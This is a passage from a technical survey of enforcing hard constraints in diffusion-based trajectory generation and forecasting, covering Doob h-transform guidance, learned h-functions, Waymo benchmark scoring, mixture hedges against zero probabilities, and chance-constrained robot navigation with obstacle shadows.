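*Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes DOIT, a method that estimates the correction during generation. At each step, DOIT simulates M continuations from the current state x. The share that end in the allowed region estimates h. To estimate ∇h, DOIT averages ∇ₓ ln K(y | x) over all M continuations, counting those that fail as zero. Here K is the Gaussian density of the next state y given x. Dividing the estimate of ∇h by the estimate of h gives the correction, which points roughly in the average direction of the first steps that led to success. The constraint does not need a gradient, because DOIT differentiates only the Gaussian.

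If no continuation succeeds, the estimated correction is zero. When h is 1%, this happens 37% of the time with 100 continuations, so the samples that most need correction often get none. In the theory, any estimate of h below M^(−1/6), where M is the number of continuations, is also raised to that value to keep the division stable. With 1,000 continuations the floor is 0.32, so a state with an h of 0.032 gets only about a tenth of the right correction.

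Zhu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the correction falls in proportion to M^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 64 times as many continuations. Their bound on the total variation distance contains the square root of this error, so halving that term takes about 4,096 times as many continuations. The bound also includes a term for finite steps and the distance between model and data divided by ρ, as in Guo and colleagues' bound.

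Fully simulating the continuations took 39.6 seconds per image with Stable Diffusion, compared with 1.3 seconds for the unmodified model. A version that predicts each finished sample in a single step took 1.7 seconds and improved an automatic score for visual appeal by about the same amount. On simulated running and walking robots, it averaged 87.6, compared with 86.1 for the next-best method that needed no training.

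All these tests used rewards that rise gradually, so they don't measure how often samples satisfy a hard constraint. The one-step prediction could be a serious weakness under such a constraint because it approximates an average of possible endings. If the allowed region is non-convex, that average can be forbidden even when every possible ending is allowed.

### Learning h from labelled data

In *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, Jaiswal and Farooque (2026) train h without running the generator. They label clean training examples with the yes-or-no test, add noise with the usual formula, and train a small network to predict the label from the noisy example. They acknowledge that this estimates the same function as classifier guidance, an established method that steers a diffusion model with a classifier trained on noisy data. Their main new result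 concerns the size of the correction.

Since ∇ln h equals ∇h/h, samples with a low chance of success h tend to get a larger correction. Some samplers lose these differences by rescaling every correction to a fixed length. In a test on small photographs, Jaiswal and Farooque replaced the length of each correction with the average at that noise level and kept the directions unchanged. Constraint satisfaction fell by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points.

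The next table shows how often the sampler met each constraint. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, give the average number of draws needed if a program discards every forbidden sample.

| Constraint | Unmodified model | With correction (strength) | Draws, unmodified | Draws, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5% of pixels clearly red | 31.3% | 97.2% (2) | 3.2 | 1.03 |
| Top half brighter than bottom half by a set amount | 23.1% | 99.5% (2) | 4.3 | 1.01 |
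| Many sharp edges | 16.5% | 99.3% (2) | 6.1 | 1.01 |
| Pale colours | 16.8% | 75.2% (2) | 6.0 | 1.33 |
| Exceptionally red image | 1.7% | 95.5–99.0% (2) | 59 | 1.01–1.05 |
| Molecule passes a drug-style filter | 54.3% | 96.8% (10) | 1.8 | 1.03 |
| Nearly grey image from Stable Diffusion | 7.2% | 60.0% (75) | 14 | 1.7 |

For the exceptionally red images, the correction cut the sampling time per allowed image by a factor of 53 to 55. For the first two constraints, corrected and rejection-sampled images were about equally close to real allowed images, with FIDs of 48.8 and 39.2 for the corrected images and 48.4 and 42.4 for the rejection-sampled ones.

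Stronger corrections reduce variety. Raising the strength from 10 to 50 increased the share of molecules that passed the filter from 96.8% to 99.5%, but reduced the share of distinct molecules from 83.2% to 63.2%. On the red images, a strength of 15 made essentially all samples satisfy the constraint but raised the FID to 93.1. At any strength other than 1, the samples also no longer follow the exact truncated distribution, even if h is perfect.

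An exact correction needs h for the model that generates the samples, but a network trained on labelled real data estimates h for the data. The two differ when the model's score is wrong or its steps are coarse. With 1,000 steps, the network's average calibration error for red pixels was 0.051 on both noisy real images and the model's runs. With 100 steps, the unmodified model's share of red images rose from 31.5% to 46.0%, and the network's calibration error on the model's runs rose to 0.155.

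Jaiswal and Farooque bound the error from starting with ordinary noise, but not the total error of the finished samples. The bound is √(I/2) / (2 · P(allowed)), where I is the information, in nats, that the noisiest state still contains about the finished sample. If I is 0.0002, the bound is 1% when half the samples are allowed and 50% when one in a hundred is.

### Why a learned h still needs a final check

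A network's correction is finite, so the Gaussian noise in the last noisy step can still carry a sample across the boundary, as in Nordenhög and Sharma's sampler that does not check where its steps end. Guo and colleagues bound the violation probability by the total variation distance from the truncated distribution. That distance is zero only if every error is zero, so the bound does not rule out violations when any error remains.

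Rejecting every sample that fails a final yes-or-no test guarantees that no violations remain. When most of the corrected sampler's samples already pass, this requires few extra draws.

The final check does not correct the proportions among the allowed samples, which still reflect the errors in h. Weighting the samples can correct these proportions. Each noisy step is a Gaussian with a known mean, so a program can compute the probability of a whole path under the original sampler and under the corrected one. Weighting each accepted sample by the original probability divided by the corrected one recovers the truncated distribution as the number of samples grows. But if h is poor, a few samples may have nearly all the weight after hundreds of steps.

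### The case for conditioning a trained model

PAL and PolyFlow require a designer to choose the type of constraint before training. With conditioning, one trained model can serve many constraints, including ones nobody had thought of when it was trained. Rejection sampling needs only a new test, so a forecaster can use a new street map as soon as it is available. A learned h needs new training unless the network takes the map as an input, but the training can be quick. Jaiswal and Farooque's networks took about seven minutes to train for the small photographs and five for Stable Diffusion, not counting labelling.

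Designers can also combine constraints by adding the corrections from separate networks. For molecules that had to pass the drug-style filter and contain a ring, this raised the share meeting both conditions from 39.6% to 78.3%. The sum is exact only if, given the noisy sample, meeting one condition doesn't change the probability of meeting the other. This would usually be false for two obstacles in a narrow street, because a path that avoids one is more likely to hit the other.

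Exact conditioning also preserves the model's learned relative probabilities among allowed paths. If a forecaster assigns twice as much probability to a path left of a building as to one on the right, and both are allowed, the ratio is still two to one after conditioning. Projection could change this ratio by moving forbidden paths to whichever side is nearer. A planner that compares likely and unlikely crossings depends on such ratios.

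## When the constraint is wrong, uncertain or broken by people

All the methods so far assume that the constraint is correct, but whether it is depends partly on what the distribution is for. When a robot samples its own next move, zero probability for unsafe moves is right, even if people sometimes make such moves. When the robot predicts what other people will do, a zero can be wrong, because people may do what the constraint forbids. If a forecaster gives jaywalking zero probability, nothing in the forecast would make the planner slow down for a pedestrian who is edging off the kerb.

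Driving research treats driving errors differently depending on whether simulated drivers are meant to drive well or to behave like people. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated drivers had to reach a goal, and the share that left the road was an error rate to minimise. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), Montali, Lambert and colleagues wanted simulated road users to behave like recorded ones, including their mistakes, because developers test self-driving cars against them. Some participants in the challenge discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues object that this trims the tail of the real distribution, because distracted drivers exist. It can also hide collisions that the self-driving car caused, which makes the car look safer than it is.

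### Physical limits and rules of behaviour

Some constraints describe what is physically possible. A pedestrian cannot stand inside a concrete wall, and a car cannot move 50 metres in a tenth of a second. A forecaster can give these events zero probability if the map and measurements are right. Other constraints, such as stopping at a red light or keeping off the grass, describe only what people usually do.

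Maps often mix the two kinds. A "non-walkable" area could contain a building, a flower bed and a road, but people regularly walk across flower beds and roads. Whether an area is physically blocked can also depend on who is moving, since a row of bollards stops a car but not a cyclist. A designer who records why each area is forbidden can apply all the restrictions to the robot's own actions and only the physical ones to its predictions of how others will move.

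### How often recorded vehicles seem to leave the road

Even a physical constraint can conflict with the data. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed validation scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic scenes with maps. In about 6% of the scenarios, observation noise made a recorded vehicle appear to hit the edge of the road. Incomplete map labels cause similar errors, for example when a car turns into a car park that the map does not show as drivable. The program that detects when a vehicle leaves the road can also be wrong. Waymo had to improve its detection around overpasses, according to the *Sim Agents* page for an earlier edition of the challenge.

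The 6% therefore measures how often the data contradict the map rather than how often drivers leave the road. Montali and colleagues note that the dataset contains few real collisions or close calls. Whatever the cause, a single data point in a forbidden region gives a model with a hard constraint a log-likelihood of minus infinity, unless annotators move the point, as they did in the campus data.

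A designer can instead model the noise. Let x be the true position, with a density q_C that is zero in the forbidden region, and let the recorded position y be x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The density of the recorded position is then

p(y) = ∫ q_C(x) · N(y; x, s²) dx,

where N is the Gaussian density. This is positive everywhere. Suppose q_C is 1 per metre in front of a wall and s is 0.1 metres. A reading 0.2 metres inside the wall then has density 0.023 and a log-likelihood of −3.8 nats, while the true position still has zero probability of being inside the wall. This approach works for sensor noise but not for a missing car park or a driver who really leaves the road.

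### How the Waymo benchmark scores a departure

In the Waymo challenge, a simulator receives a map and about one second of recorded motion, and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For each measurement, a program makes a histogram from the 32 versions and looks up the probability of the recorded value. The 2023 edition used nine measurements, including speed, distance to the road edge, and whether a vehicle left the road. The final score is a weighted average of these probabilities over all scenarios, with double weight for collisions and road departures.

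According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the standing leaderboard uses the 2025 metrics, which add traffic-light violations. These count towards the map-based part of the score, along with road departures and distance to the road edge (*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, 2026). A related challenge, described in Waymo's *Scenario Generation*, counts off-road driving and traffic-light violations at every time step.

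The 2023 program adds 0.1 to the count in every histogram bin to avoid zeros. If none of the 32 versions leaves the road but the recorded vehicle does, the simulator scores 0.1/32.2, or about 0.003, instead of zero.

Wang and colleagues show the effect in one scenario where noise put the recorded vehicle over the road edge. Their basic model had an off-road rate of 6.7% and an off-road score of 0.771. Reinforcement learning that rewarded safer driving cut the rate to 0.5%, but it also lowered the off-road score to 0.176 and the overall realism score from 0.700 to 0.550. Wang and colleagues consider this scoring unfair to safer methods.

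However, the 2023 formula can favour a simulator whose vehicles never leave the road when it is applied over many scenarios, because it averages probabilities instead of their logarithms. Suppose each scenario has one vehicle, 6% of the recorded vehicles appear to leave the road, and nothing in the input shows which ones will. The table compares a simulator whose vehicles never leave the road with one whose vehicles leave it at about the recorded rate.

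| Simulated futures that leave the road | Average probability of the recorded outcome | Average logarithm (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.937 | −0.35 |
| 2 of 32 | 0.883 | −0.23 |

The first simulator has the higher benchmark average, while the second has the higher log-likelihood. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues generated extra futures and kept the safest, the off-road rate fell from 15.3% to 5.2% and the map-based score rose from 0.840 to 0.864. Some of this gain probably came from removing the model's errors, since 15.3% seems far above the recorded rate. A high benchmark score therefore does not show that a simulator leaves the road as often as real drivers do.

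### Why later evidence cannot correct a zero

A wrong zero also prevents a system from learning. Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying it by how well the hypothesis explains the new evidence, so a probability of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name Cromwell's rule for the advice to give probability zero only to what is logically impossible. The name refers to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell asked the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

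Suppose a forecaster gives a pedestrian a 0.1% probability of crossing against the lights. The pedestrian then steps forward, which is 100 times as likely for someone who is about to cross than for someone who is not. The probability of crossing rises to 9.1%, and a second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 90.9%. If the forecaster had started with a probability of zero, it would still be zero after both signs.

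When a position tracker's constraint rules out the true position, further readings can narrow its estimate around a wrong one. Suppose a tracker gives equal probability to every position on the pavement and zero to the road, and its sensor has a standard error of 0.3 metres. If a pedestrian is in the road and the sensor reports a position 1.5 metres from the kerb, the tracker treats the reading as a large error and places the pedestrian on the pavement, on average about 6 centimetres from the kerb. After five such readings, the average distance from the kerb falls to about 1 centimetre.

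### Keeping a small probability for surprises

The usual hedge mixes the constrained model q_C with an unconstrained model r:

p(x) = (1 − d) · q_C(x) + d · r(x),

where d is the weight on the unconstrained model. At any allowed point, p is at least (1 − d) · q_C, so the log-likelihood of ordinary data falls by at most −ln(1 − d). With d = 0.001, that is about 0.001 nats.

An outcome in the forbidden region now has a large but finite penalty. If r spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 square metres of forbidden ground, the log-likelihood of a person appearing at a point there is ln(0.001/1,000), or −13.8 nats. Bayesian updating also works again, because no outcome that r allows starts with zero probability.

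The best value of d depends on how often data fall in the forbidden region. If r covers only that region and a share s of the data lies there, the log-likelihood is highest at d = s. When s is 1%, setting d to 0.1% puts the average log-likelihood 0.014 nats below its maximum, and setting d to 10% puts it 0.071 nats below. A rough estimate of d is therefore good enough for the fit. A network could also set d for each input, with a higher value for a pedestrian who is running for a bus.

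The hedge removes the guarantee that violations have zero probability. Their probability becomes d times the probability that r gives to the forbidden region, so it can be as high as d. A robot that sampled ten actions a second from this mixture with d = 0.001 could choose a forbidden one every 100 seconds on average. The hedge therefore belongs in the forecaster, not in the part of the system that chooses actions. Even in the forecaster, r can be zero inside walls, so that the only violations with positive probability are of rules that people break.

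A few samples drawn from the mixture would usually include none from r. With d = 0.001, 32 samples have only about a 3.2% chance of including one. A planner that needs to prepare for jaywalkers should draw some samples directly from r and weight them by d.

### Obstacles in uncertain positions

A robot's estimate of an obstacle's position is often only approximate, so the exact forbidden region is uncertain. The strongest available guarantee is then usually a bound on the probability of a collision. Engineers call a requirement to meet such a bound a chance constraint.

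Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, derive such a bound from "shadows". A region X is an ε-shadow of an obstacle O if

P(O lies entirely inside X) ≥ 1 − ε.

Suppose a robot estimates the distance to a flat wall with a standard error of 10 centimetres. A shadow with ε = 1% extends 23 centimetres in front of the wall's estimated position, one with ε = 0.1% extends 31 centimetres, and one with ε = 0.001% extends 43 centimetres. If the errors are Gaussian, a much lower risk takes only a little more space.

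A shadow has to contain the whole obstacle, so marking only the points that are individually likely to be occupied is not enough. Suppose a post stands in one of ten places across a corridor, each with probability 10%. Each place is probably empty, but a robot that sweeps across all ten is certain to hit the post.

Axelrod and colleagues build shadows for obstacles with flat faces. They assume the numbers describing each face follow a Gaussian distribution, which can result from fitting planes to sensor readings. For an obstacle with m faces, they compute a region for each face that fails with probability at most ε/m. The intersection of these regions is an ε-shadow of the obstacle.

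### Adding up the risks

If the space the robot sweeps through avoids every shadow, the probability of hitting any obstacle is at most the sum of the ε values, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, and it does not depend on the length of the path.

With ten obstacles and ε = 0.1% for each, the union bound on the probability that some obstacle extends beyond its shadow is 1%. If the errors are independent, the actual probability is 0.996%, so the bound is nearly exact. But if all ten errors come from one mistake about the robot's own position, the probability could be as low as 0.1%. The bound would then still be valid but ten times too high, and the robot might reject a safe path.

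Giving every obstacle the same ε also wastes part of the allowed risk on distant obstacles. For a given path, Axelrod and colleagues enlarge each obstacle's shadow until it almost touches the path. A larger shadow has a smaller ε, so a distant obstacle adds almost nothing to the total risk. The search needs few steps even for tiny risks. In one example, the program certified a collision probability of at most 0.0022% with six collision checks per obstacle, and the same path failed when every obstacle had an equal share of the risk.

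A designer can use the shadows as the forbidden region in any of the exact methods. If the constraint also covers the lines between predicted positions, the generated path has zero probability of entering a shadow, and the collision probability is at most the sum of the ε values. PAL would need straight-edged polygons that enclose the shadows, because the shadows can have curved edges. The bound applies only to obstacles the robot knows about, since an unseen obstacle has no shadow.

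### When the robot changes its plan

Replanning can push the total risk above the limit. Axelrod and colleagues describe a robot that may take a collision risk of at most 0.3. It starts on a path with that risk, almost all of it from the first obstacle. After passing this obstacle safely, it switches to a shorter path whose remaining risk is again 0.3. Each plan meets the limit, but the total probability of a collision is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

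The remedy is to add the risk already taken to the risk of the remaining plan and keep the total below the limit. Without this running total, a robot that takes a new, independent 0.1% risk of collision on each of 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of at least one collision.

### Learning the probability that a plan is safe

Some newer controllers estimate the risk with a network instead of deriving it from a model of the obstacles. *BC-MPPI* (Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues, 2025) starts from a controller that simulates many random variations of a plan and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better. It then multiplies each weight by the estimated probability that the variation satisfies every constraint.

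For each constraint, the network predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a value that is positive if the plan violates the constraint. The estimated probability of satisfying the constraint is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If μ is −1 and σ is 0.5, this probability is 97.7%, so the variation keeps almost all of its weight. If μ is 0.5 and σ is the same, it keeps only 15.9%.

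Ezeji and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone in scenarios with 3 to 15 obstacles. In the most complex scenarios, the method had fewer collisions than the standard controller, which discards unsafe variations. A version that only added a penalty for violations never reached the target.

These results do not bound the violation probability. On test data, the network explained only 8% of the variance in the quantity it was trained to predict, so its probabilities are rough estimates. The weights are also relative, so if every variation is unsafe, the controller still averages them and acts on the result. The average of safe variations can also hit an obstacle, because the free space is not convex.

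### The case for an explicit rule

Despite all these problems, those who favour hard constraints can still argue that a written rule is easier to correct than a leak. Someone looking at a map can see that a car park is missing and add it. In an unconstrained network, the probability of entering a forbidden area depends on all the parameters and can change whenever someone retrains the network. Axelrod and colleagues also point out that a separate program can check a path against a set of shadows with little computation, so a robot can have a second, independent safety check.

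The probability a model leaks into forbidden areas is also a poor forecast of how often people will break the rules. None of the recorded campus trajectories entered a forbidden area, yet for some of them the mixture networks trained by Kurscheidt and colleagues put a lot of probability in those areas. This leak reflects the shape of the bell curves in the mixture.

An explicit rule also makes contradictions easy to detect. If a sensor repeatedly reports people in an area where the rule sets the probability to zero, then the rule, the map or the sensor is wrong, and the system can flag the area for a person to check. A leaky model gives the same reports a low but nonzero probability, so they are harder to distinguish from chance.

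Designers can also add a margin for errors in the map, which has to enlarge the forbidden region for a planner and shrink it for a forecaster. If a wall's position is uncertain by 20 centimetres, the planner should treat an extra 20 centimetres in front of the wall as forbidden, while the forecaster should allow people to appear up to 20 centimetres behind the mapped line.

If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a forecaster with a 30-centimetre margin still gives zero probability to about one in 740 readings of a person standing right at the wall. No reasonable margin covers a jaywalker in the middle of the road. For rules that people break, the mixture keeps some of the advantages of an explicit rule, because d is a single number that a designer can inspect, compare with recorded behaviour and change.
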